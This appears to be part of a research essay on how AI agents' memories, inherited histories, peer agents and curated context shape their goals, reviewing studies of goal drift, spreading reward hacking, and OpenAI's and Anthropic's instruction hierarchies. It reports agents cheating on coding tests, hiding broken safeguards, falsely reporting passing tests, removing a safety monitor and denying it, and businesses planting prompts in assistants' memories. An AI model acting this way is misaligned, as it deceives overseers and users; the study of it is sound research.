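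Newer models did better on the confirmation test, and Fable 5 was barely affected, but the improvement didn't carry over to every test. After a user complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Fable 5's notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%. In a third test, agents spent ten sessions legitimately updating out-of-date software tests, then received programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. Their notes raised the cheating rate by 4 points for Sonnet 4.6 but from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's rate went from 18% to 19% overall, but from 22% to 34% among runs that finished. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but when a correct test exposed a broken safeguard, its notes from the same kind of sessions led it to hide the problem 96% of the time, up from 36%.

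An agent's own notes usually did more harm than full transcripts, although in the table Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with transcripts. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier conversations, and the step that extracts memories accounted for much of the increase. Short notes often lose the circumstances in which the user said something, which a transcript keeps.

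Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose failures and loaded the note automatically at the start of each session. In a store with hundreds of notes, the purchasing agent might never retrieve the one about cable ties. A retrieved note can also be out of date, though some models handle that well. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a very small model repeated an old value from memory in 19% of trials even though a reliable tool gave the right one, while three somewhat larger models almost never did. But making the old note look more recent increased the harm for the larger models.

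Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether memory caused a change in an agent's behaviour. A purchasing agent that takes more risks in June than in January might have built up bad notes, or it might be getting different requests. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by saving copies of the memory at different ages and giving the same requests to an agent using each copy. The copies are read-only, so the test can't add to them.

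### Businesses that ask assistants to remember them

Outsiders also try to write to an agent's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had used over 50 distinct prompts to ask AI assistants to remember a business as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Its security researchers found the prompts over 60 days in links that appeared in email traffic. The companies were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor, and they hid the prompts behind ordinary-looking features of their web pages. Several of the prompts concerned health or financial advice.

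The finding is strong evidence that businesses are trying to gain this kind of influence. If an attempt succeeds, the entry is stored with the user's own preferences, and the assistant may treat it as one of them. That would be a clear case of an embedded objective, since neither the user nor the operator has agreed to favour the company. The wording is also ambiguous in the same way as the "trusted" supplier label.

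It is unknown how much influence the companies gained. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, which doesn't show how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the request, or how many recommendations changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a compromised assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security products, including one it recommends for finding such links. However, a search of email traffic would miss requests that appeared only on websites, so there may have been more attempts than the report suggests.

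A direct test would compare an assistant's answers to the same shopping or research questions with and without the planted entry. Most of the published examples are requests to trust a company as a source on some subject, so the answers might cite the company more often without leading anyone to buy from it. The test would also need to check whether the assistant stores the request in the first place.

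Tests of coding agents in July 2026 found that outside text seldom got into their memory files, but that the agents often obeyed text already there. Limiting who can write to memory, which is a matter of governance, is therefore more promising than relying on the agent to disregard a bad entry. Most assistants also let users view and delete what is stored, but a buyer who has no reason to doubt a recommendation is unlikely to look for the entry behind it.

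## Following precedent: inherited histories and the conduct of other agents

An agent that reads a log of past actions may carry on in the same way, even though the log, unlike an agent's notes, doesn't state a lesson such as "don't ask for confirmation". Suppose the purchasing agent's instructions are to keep total costs down, and its context includes forty orders that an earlier agent placed with the more expensive supplier. The new agent might treat them as a mistake to correct, a sign of what the company really wants, or a pattern to continue. Companies create this situation whenever they switch an agent to a different model partway through a task or let several agents read each other's work.

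### A fund with one goal and pressure toward another

The investment-fund simulation that Arike and colleagues built in 2025 suits this question because the stated goal is very clear. The system prompt sets a single aim, either profit or low carbon emissions, and the emails and news articles that favour the other aim contain no instruction to adopt it. Every quarter the model receives a budget, a list of stocks and growth forecasts, and it can look up each company's emissions.

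Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the simulation with newer models and a simpler measure of drift:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Mₜ) / Tₜ

Here Sₜ is the money in stocks that suit the system prompt's goal at quarter t, Mₜ is the money in stocks that suit the rival goal, and Tₜ is the total budget. Suppose a fund with a profit goal has 10 million, with 7 million in fast-growing stocks and 3 million in green ones. The difference is 4 million, or 40% of the budget, so drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the agent invests everything, the score is the share of money in the wrong stocks. Idle cash counts as half wrong, so an agent that bought nothing would score 0.5. The score describes the portfolio at one moment, so an agent can return to zero by replacing the wrong stocks with suitable ones.

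The 2025 study used a more elaborate score, which compared each run with one free of pressure and counted wrong purchases separately from failures to sell. Its four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) are long out of date. With a profit goal and a plain prompt, their drift in purchases ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Calling profit the "one and only goal" significantly reduced this drift for every model. The models had more trouble when the system prompt told them to pursue profit until the firm reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards, mostly by failing to sell what they already held.

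That pattern could arise because the instruction loses influence as more text separates it from the decision, or because the model copies its own earlier replies. To test the first explanation, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly far lower. To test the second, they kept the messages from the simulated world but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, as one would expect if the agents were imitating them instead of trading. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. But it favours copying over a change in the agents' goals, since the meaningless strings contained nothing about profit or emissions.

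They also had two of the models continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini stayed closer to its goal when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had made no wrong purchases in 240 runs of the goal-switching tests, made some when it continued GPT-4o mini's record. Most of these differences weren't significant either.

### Taking over a weaker agent's work

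Menon and colleagues focused on such handovers. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-235B, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without extended reasoning. Each stock-trading experiment used 10 random seeds, which vary the stocks on offer and the messages. Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted from the profit goal over 30 quarters.

The researchers then gave the same models a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed for 30 quarters while drifting toward green stocks. Each model ran the fund for ten more quarters under a system prompt that still set profit as the goal. In a second test, called goal reversal, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change, and watched the next ten quarters. A third test measured obedience to the system prompt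 when its goal was profit and the goal in the first user message was low emissions, with no other pressure.

| Model | After taking over the drifting fund | After the goal reversal | Obeyed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to profit | Adopted the new goal | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to profit | Adopted the new goal | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually named the right goal, recovered only partly | Adopted the new goal | Rarely |
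| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Adopted the new goal | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually named the right goal, recovered only partly | Usually adopted the new goal | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted somewhat | Kept the old goal | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal | More often than any model but the two GPTs |

A model that takes over the fund inherits a portfolio as well as a transcript, and its drift score starts high unless it sells. Some of the measured drift therefore comes from keeping inherited stocks. In the hardest handover, GPT-4o mini had cut emissions for 32 quarters, as instructed, and then run the fund for ten more in which it should have pursued profit. Only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and put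 each new budget into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the old green ones. In a similar run without a handover, Qwen called two green stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had explicitly told it to sell.

Unclear prompts explain part of this. The researchers added a line to the system prompt stating that the agent should reallocate earlier investments too. GPT-5-mini had drifted after the handover without that line but consistently returned to profit with it, probably because the prompt had left unclear whether its predecessor's decisions could still be changed. The line helped most of the other models little or not at all, so a clearer prompt wouldn't have been enough for them. A company that hands the purchasing agent's work to a new model could still avoid some trouble by stating whether existing contracts stand.

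The goal reversal is harder to dismiss as inertia, because Qwen and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept buying for profit with new money. They may have missed the edit, or they may have given more weight to 15 quarters of their own conduct. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning noticed it, wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", and decided to sell its high-emission stocks at once.

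### Patients in place of stocks

Menon and colleagues repeated the main tests in a simulated emergency room, with five seeds. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition, while reports of deaths and complaints pushed it toward treating the sickest first. Drift was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the number that could have been. A low score here measures obedience rather than good conduct, since most people would think better of an agent that drifted.

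Most of the newer models again drifted little under pressure. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and, more surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Handovers did much less damage than in the stock market setting. Only Qwen failed to recover well after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted under pressure, and only Qwen and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover well after a handover that involved a switch of goals.

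The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a fund, though they also mention simulation length and the models' own values. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, so the successor has less of the predecessor's work to undo. If that is right, handovers should be riskier in jobs where much of the earlier work persists, such as purchasing under long contracts, than in jobs that start fresh every day.

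### Why obedience was a poor guide

Model developers train agents to give the system prompt priority over a user's message. The two GPT models did this and were also hard to lead astray, but the two traits mostly didn't go together in the other models. Qwen was fairly obedient to the system prompt but drifted in nearly every handover. The Gemini models usually followed the user over the system prompt, yet they adopted the reversed goal without difficulty.

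The obedience test presents two explicit orders and measures which one the agent ranks higher. After a handover, there is no competing order, so the agent has to notice that a long run of past actions doesn't fit its instructions and then reverse those actions. An agent could be good at ranking orders and bad at noticing the mismatch, as Qwen seems to be. Seven configurations are too few to measure the relationship between the two skills precisely, but the study shows that an operator shouldn't take a good result on conflicting instructions as evidence that an agent will resist a bad history.

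Another weakness of experiments with inserted histories is that the model may recognise the history as someone else's. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts in which "their" earlier turns described misaligned actions. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. That figure has no control for false alarms, and models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never remarked on a foreign turn. But in separate trials on trivial preferences, models often went back to their usual answer without identifying the inserted text as foreign. A model that resists an inserted history might therefore be less resistant to one it wrote itself. The goal reversal avoids this problem because each model wrote its own history. Handovers between models also avoid it, in a sense, because the history is foreign in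 deployment too.

### Inherited cheating in late-2026 models

The models in the trading study are about a year old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer models on a different kind of handover, in which a weaker model had already cheated on a coding test, written a false record or endorsed misconduct. The model taking over had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve by itself.

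Five leading models passed 97% of these tasks when they started the work themselves, but 81% when they took it over. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the handovers, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol (89%), GPT-6 Astra (84%), Claude Fable 5.1 (70%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (64%). Most of the failures were in coding, where the models failed 56 of 165 handovers. In 44 of those 56, the cheat was still in the finished code.

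The new model had often noticed the cheat and said it was wrong. In one case, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a false answer so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, described the test as a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar case where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Astra left the edit in place and Opus undid it.

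As with the unsold green stocks, these are mostly failures to undo something. They don't show that the new model would have cheated if it had started the task. Showing it exactly what its predecessor had changed reduced the number of runs in which edited tests survived from 17 of 18 to 1 of 18. This helped much less with code written to satisfy a faulty test, which survived in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22.

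### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a precedent from other agents working alongside them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, but allowed them to stop and explain the problem instead.

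Agents in teams could open a shared file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so a successful cheat went into the file as accepted work. Of the agents in teams of 4 and 16 who saw an accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents working alone had cheated 7% of the time.

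The agents ran on six commercial models, but 16,129 of them ran on just one, gpt-5.6-luna. A single accepted cheat in the record raised that model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record showed an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

To test whether one cheat could spread through a large organisation, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to always submit honest code. The share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is more confounded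 than the ones with planted records, because after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who saw a cheat. Frustration may also contribute, since in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although none had seen a cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating spreads, but with a different ranking of models. They trained small models to the point of cheating, then showed the resulting code to other agents as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the more contagious type of cheat in 52% to 85% of cases, depending on the number of examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69% to 77%. GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%, though its rate rose to between 15% and 25% on problems where it had failed at first and received feedback. Hu and colleagues point out that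 a model with a low rate may be either unable or unwilling to use a cheat. Together, these results and Claude Opus 5.5's mixed record are a reason not to call any model immune based on one test.

They also worked out when cheating should grow as agents pass code along a chain. Suppose a small share x of the code in circulation is a cheat, and each agent reads k examples. The chance that one of the examples is a cheat is then about kx. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none solves the problem honestly with probability u, the share of cheats in the next round is about kxθ/u. The share therefore grows if

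R = kθ/u

is greater than 1, and shrinks if it is less. With five examples and a 6% chance of copying, R is 0.6 when agents solve half of the problems honestly, but 1.5 when they solve only a fifth. Cheating should thus spread most readily on hard problems, where little honest work is available to dilute it. In the experiments, cheats did tend to die out over the full range of problems, but on hard ones they persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left.

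Teammates can also pressure an agent by agreeing with each other. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more supported the request. It approved in only 8% when the other fifteen teammates were neutral, so team size didn't cause the increase. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

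### Copied conduct or a new goal

An agent that cheats after seeing an example of cheating might have acquired a new goal, such as passing tests by any means. It might also have learned a method it hadn't thought of, or concluded that its employer doesn't mind cheating. Vaid's experiments distinguish between the last two explanations fairly well. The table combines results from several of these experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna.

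| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such sentence | 64% |
| The cheat with an "accepted" label | 81% |
| The cheat with the sentence | 88% |
| The cheat with both | 96% |

Vaid emphasises permission, and the second row supports that, since those agents had no example to copy. But an example with no sign of official approval had an even larger effect. The experiments differed in other ways, so small gaps between rows mean little. An example may also imply some permission, because it shows that a colleague was willing to do the same thing.

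Two more results show that neither explanation is enough alone. Copying fell from 96% to 68% after the addition of a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, which makes sense if agents care about permission. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

The evidence for a new goal is weaker. A pursued goal has to explain an agent's choices across varied situations, so an agent whose goal was now to pass tests by any means should also cheat on the next problem. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But the first problem was still in their context, so this could be further copying. The effect mostly disappeared without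 the first problem's record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, and in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The trading results are more mixed. Agents that kept the old green stocks but spent new money on profitable ones hadn't adopted an environmental goal, or they would have bought more green stocks too. Qwen did buy green stocks after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and wrote of "our commitment to sustainability". That looks more like a new goal, but GPT-4o mini's replies were full of similar language, so Qwen may have copied both the purchases and the reasons for them.

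A better test would create a situation where repeating the old conduct no longer serves the goal it seems to express. If a green company in the portfolio became a heavy polluter, an agent that had come to care about emissions would sell, while one that was only continuing a pattern would keep buying. In the coding experiments, researchers could block the cheat shown in the record but leave a different one possible. An agent bent on passing would look for the other cheat, while one that was only copying the record would probably give up. Researchers could also let honest code pass if the agent did some extra work, which Vaid's problems never allowed, and see how much work it would do to avoid cheating.

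The remedy depends on whether the agent is only copying the record or has adopted a goal from it. If it is only copying, a fresh session without the old record should restore its conduct. A goal that had been written into its notes or identity file would return when those were loaded again. Vaid hasn't yet tested the obvious precaution of deleting a rejected cheat from a shared record instead of leaving it visible with a label.

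## Whose text is supposed to count

In those experiments, nobody with authority over the agents told them to copy a teammate's cheat or hold on to a predecessor's bad investments. The software put text about the cheat or the investments in the same context as the agents' instructions, and the agents had to decide how much weight to give each passage. Model developers have published rules for this and train their models to follow them. The rules work fairly well when strangers try to give an agent orders, but they are less helpful when the text comes from colleagues, who write most of what the purchasing agent reads.

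### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, a public description of how its GPT models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones, an ordering OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), lists the same five levels in the new version.

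| Level | Whose instructions have it | Who can set aside the Spec's own rules at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's, in the Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI's | OpenAI, for example for younger users |
| Developer | Those of businesses that build on the model | OpenAI and those businesses |
| User | Those of the person using the product | The businesses and the user, if they do so explicitly |
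| Guideline | Only the Spec's weakest defaults | The businesses and the user, even by implication |

In the purchasing example, the company is the operator, which OpenAI calls the "developer". If the company tells the agent to buy only from audited suppliers, the buyer can't cancel that rule but can choose freely among those suppliers.

Below these levels, the 2025 version has a "No Authority" category, which covers quoted text, file attachments, images, tool results and the model's own earlier messages. The model must treat any instructions it finds there as information. If an agent finds an instruction on a web page to recommend a product, it should therefore treat the instruction as a fact about the page. Likewise, a log of forty past orders doesn't oblige the agent to place another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the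 hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

An agent that ignored every instruction in every file would be useless, so OpenAI lets people with authority delegate all or part of it to other text. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator passes on a customer's communication preferences and tells the model to use them only for style. The preferences include a closing phrase and a demand for free shipping. The model should add the phrase but refuse the free shipping. People can also delegate without saying so. A programmer who asks for a new feature presumably wants the agent to follow the project's AGENTS.md file.

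The model has to judge how far such unspoken delegation goes. OpenAI tells it to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. A file's location matters too. An AGENTS.md file in the working folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

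Another root-level rule in the 2025 version allows the model to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it, which rules out adopting a goal such as earning revenue for OpenAI. If an agent came to favour supplier B because of something in its context that no principal had approved, it would be breaking this rule, even if it had not disobeyed an explicit order.

### What OpenAI now asks of memory

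For an agent with a memory, the main addition to OpenAI's Model Spec in October 2026 is a subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. The 2025 version already included an instruction to consider a user's history when interpreting instructions, but it had no separate section on how to do so.

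KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the change, describes several of the new rules. The model shouldn't use a piece of context just because it is available, since it may be outdated or open to misreading. It shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user asks for that. It should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. For example, a purchasing department's agent that pays invoices automatically should stop and ask if the payee's bank details have changed.

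These rules address the failure in which agents treated "you don't need to check with me" as general permission, but they don't require the model to discard old requests. 日本時事新聞 reports an example in which a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait.

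Some of the other changes leave more to context. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style and expects users' preferences to fill the gap. It also moved the rule on limiting side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, from the root level to the user level. Users can now explicitly relax that rule, although Mowshowitz cites an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference. By contrast, OpenAI's list of risks now has a separate category for manipulation by third parties, which the 2025 version mentioned as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal.

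KIberblick reports that OpenAI also wants the model to answer fully and accurately when users ask how context affected an answer. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should, where possible, work remembered information in silently or naturally. That is sensible for a user's preferred units of measurement, but if a business has planted a recommendation in the agent's memory, a buyer whose answer doesn't mention that memory has no reason to ask where the recommendation came from.

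### Anthropic's principals and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic published its rules for Claude in January 2026 as a long essay on values and judgement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It gives Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one.

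Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them on the email's authority, but it should take into account that the email contains them when it works out what its principals want. The same goes for messages from other AI agents that aren't its principals. If such an agent reports that someone has approved an action, Claude should treat the message as a report that it may need to check, not as the approval itself.

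OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on whose text should count, but their approaches differ. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI assigns a level of authority to each kind of message, while Anthropic asks Claude to judge how much to trust each source, including how easily someone could have tampered with the channel it came through.

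Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct that is comparable, at least in outline. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the draft sets out a chain of command. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task. All three developers therefore put their own rules above anything an operator or user can write.

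### Three texts in favour of supplier B

The buyer has asked for the cheapest reliable supplier. That is A, by a margin of 5 on the original figures, so the agent should order from A unless something in its context changes the comparison.

Suppose the buyer explicitly asks for the cheapest supplier, and the agent finds the line "prefer B" in the procurement team's wiki. The buyer's request has authority. The wiki line has none under OpenAI's rules, and under Anthropic's it comes from a document, not a principal. If the line were an obvious intrusion, such as an order to pay B's invoices without review, the distinction between information and instruction would be enough, and the agent would ignore the order.

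"Prefer B" is harder to handle because it is also evidence of what the company wants. The procurement team may have written it because the company has a volume contract with B, in which case the company does want the agent to use B. Both developers tell their models to work out what their principals intend, so a passage with no authority can still change the order by changing the agent's view of what someone with authority wants. The agent could draw the same conclusion if a curator instead wrote "B is the company's preferred supplier", which contains no instruction. With either wording, the agent should probably tell the buyer about the line and ask, since the difference is only 5 and a volume contract would be easy to confirm.

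The rules also give little guidance on how to rank departments within one company. Both documents treat an operator as a single party, but procurement, finance and operations all write for the purchasing agent and may want different things. The procurement team is hardly a third party in the way that an unknown website is, but the company as a whole did not approve every line in the wiki either. In OpenAI's 2025 example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on the company's wiki, and the page includes directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should stop and ask. Almost anyone would be suspicious of that page, so the example doesn't show how to treat a line as unalarming as "prefer B". Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have such clear-cut answers that they teach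 little about difficult cases.

Now suppose the text is a memory that reads "the user likes B". OpenAI's new subsection helps here if the agent knows where the note came from. If the buyer once said "I always want B for steel parts", that stated preference conflicts with today's request, much like the request about sweets, and the agent should ask which one holds. If the agent inferred the preference from ten past orders, it should follow today's explicit request for the cheapest supplier. If the note came from a link on B's website, it doesn't record the buyer's preference.

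All three histories can leave the same four words in the memory store. The agent can apply the rule only if the original note recorded who said what. In Liang and colleagues' memory experiments, most notes were broader than what the user had said. The rule is therefore partly a requirement for whoever designs the memory store, though OpenAI addresses it to the model.

The policy file is the clearest case, because its formal status can depend on how the software delivers it, even when the wording is the same. If the company puts "choose B unless it costs over 15 more" in its system prompt, the line has the operator's authority. B costs 110 and A costs 100, so the agent should order from B even though the buyer asked for the cheapest supplier. This isn't an embedded objective, because a principal has approved it. If the agent opens the same file with a tool, the file has no authority by default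 under OpenAI's rules, and the agent has to judge whether the company meant it to apply.

In effect, everyone who can edit what an operator loads also has the operator's authority. Suppose a procurement officer with a friend at B adds the line to the policy file and nobody reviews it. The line is now in the system prompt, and a legitimate business might have an unstated reason to prefer one supplier, so a well-behaved agent would probably follow it under either company's rules.

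Other texts favour B without containing any instructions. Someone can define "reliable" as "has passed our audit", put the cost of a late delivery at 150, or fill the knowledge base with true reports of A's delays. These are all information, which the agent is supposed to use under the rules. One-sided evidence can therefore change whether the agent orders from A or B, even when everyone, including the agent and the curator, follows every rule about instructions.

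### What the rules achieve, and what they assume

The case for such rules is still strong. Without a ranking, the agent might follow whichever passage in its context is most recent or most forceful. A ranking lets the agent first check whether a source had any right to make a demand, so it doesn't have to judge whether every demand is wise. Operators can also predict more of what the agent will do, and a buyer whose agent obeys a stranger's web page can point to a published standard that the agent failed to meet.

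The rules also make it harder to influence the agent. A supplier that can't give the agent orders has to persuade it with claims, which people can check. The agent can disregard a line on B's website that reads "agents must choose B", and it can compare B's claim of 99% on-time delivery with the company's own records. This protection is incomplete, since a supplier can still mislead by choosing which true claims to make, but the agent is better off than one that accepts orders from anybody.

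Critics can fairly object that the model often can't tell who wrote a text, and OpenAI concedes much of this. In its 2025 version, OpenAI warns operators that, without special formatting, it can be "extremely difficult" for the model to distinguish malicious instructions in outside text from the operator's own. The application assigns each message a role, which identifies the channel that delivered the text but not its author. The "user" role also serves as a catch-all for data the application wants to supply, and an operator can insert messages labelled as the model's own that the model never wrote.

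Pasted text shows the problem on a small scale. If the buyer copies a supplier's email into a request without quotation marks, the model receives all of it as the buyer's words. OpenAI tells the model to guess which part was pasted and treat it as if it were in quotation marks. The earlier experiments with inserted turns suggest that models can do this to some extent when asked but seldom do it unprompted.

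Summaries make authorship even harder to trace. When a model condenses a long session, it may merge the buyer's request, a passage from the wiki and its own guesses into one paragraph. A passage that had no authority when the agent read it can then reappear as part of the task description.

If the software labels text reliably, the model can tell a web page from a system prompt quite well without identifying who wrote either. Anthropic's advice to match trust to the security of the channel also helps, because a file that only employees can edit is safer than a page that anyone can edit. But it doesn't help with the procurement officer, an employee who is allowed to edit the file.

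### How well models follow the ranking

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before revising the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests the company released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Spec. Because the Spec also covers honesty, sensitive topics and personality, a good overall score could hide a weakness in handling text from different sources.

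Other experiments give more specific results, although most were designed to answer other questions. In Liang and colleagues' memory tests, an agent's own note often outweighed the system prompt's instruction to be careful with irreversible actions, though the note should have had less authority. The effect was far smaller in Fable 5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that training can greatly reduce the problem, at least for that kind of note.

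A teammate's file has no authority under OpenAI's Model Spec. Yet in Vaid's coding experiments with one of OpenAI's own models, gpt-5.6-luna, a single cheat marked "accepted" in such a file more than doubled the share of agents that broke their instructions. The agents may not have treated the file as an order. If they took the "accepted" label as a sign of permission, it influenced them in the same indirect way that "prefer B" can affect a purchase.

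A model can learn that an operator outranks a user and still accept a document's account of what the operator wants. Tests with openly conflicting orders are therefore a poor guide to cases where the conflict isn't open, as the trading simulation results also suggest.

To measure this in the purchasing case, a researcher could put "prefer B" in turn on an outside web page, in the wiki, in a memory and in the system prompt, keep everything else the same, and count the orders for B. An agent that follows the ranking should almost always choose B when the line is in the system prompt, almost never choose it because of the web page, and often ask when the line is in the wiki or a memory. Equal rates in all four places would show that the agent ignores the source.

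The researcher could then repeat the test, replacing the instruction with a claim about B's punctuality. The agent should give most weight to the source with the best delivery records, which may well be the wiki. An operator has the authority to tell the agent which supplier to use, but that doesn't make the operator's claims about how often B is late accurate.

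## Does whoever controls the context set the goals?

Published rules specify who may give an agent orders, but someone else may determine what it pursues in practice. In *Context Engineering*, Vishnyakova (2026) tells managers that "whoever controls the agent's context controls its behavior". If that is right, the editors of the procurement wiki have more influence over the purchasing agent than the buyer who types the request. The argument for this claim has four premises.

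1. What an agent pursues depends on its training and its context.
2. Within one deployment the training is fixed, so differences in what the agent pursues come from the context.
3. Curators decide more of the context than the principals do.
4. The agent does not correct for the curators' choices.

Therefore, curators effectively set the agent's goals.

The first premise is roughly right. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, traces an agent's goals to six sources: the training data, the rewards in alignment training, the rewards in training on problems with checkable answers, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. The first three are part of training, and the other three reach the model as context. Chance also plays a part, since a model can respond differently to the same text. Software limits such as a spending cap also restrict what an agent does, whatever its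 goal. Neither point weakens the argument much, but the other premises are less sound than the first.

### A cause that doesn't vary

Suppose the purchasing agent works with ten different contexts and refuses to pay a bribe in all ten. Its training is probably the main reason it refuses, but comparing the ten cases wouldn't show this, because its conduct doesn't vary. Someone who looks only at differences in conduct would therefore credit the context with everything and overlook whatever stayed the same.

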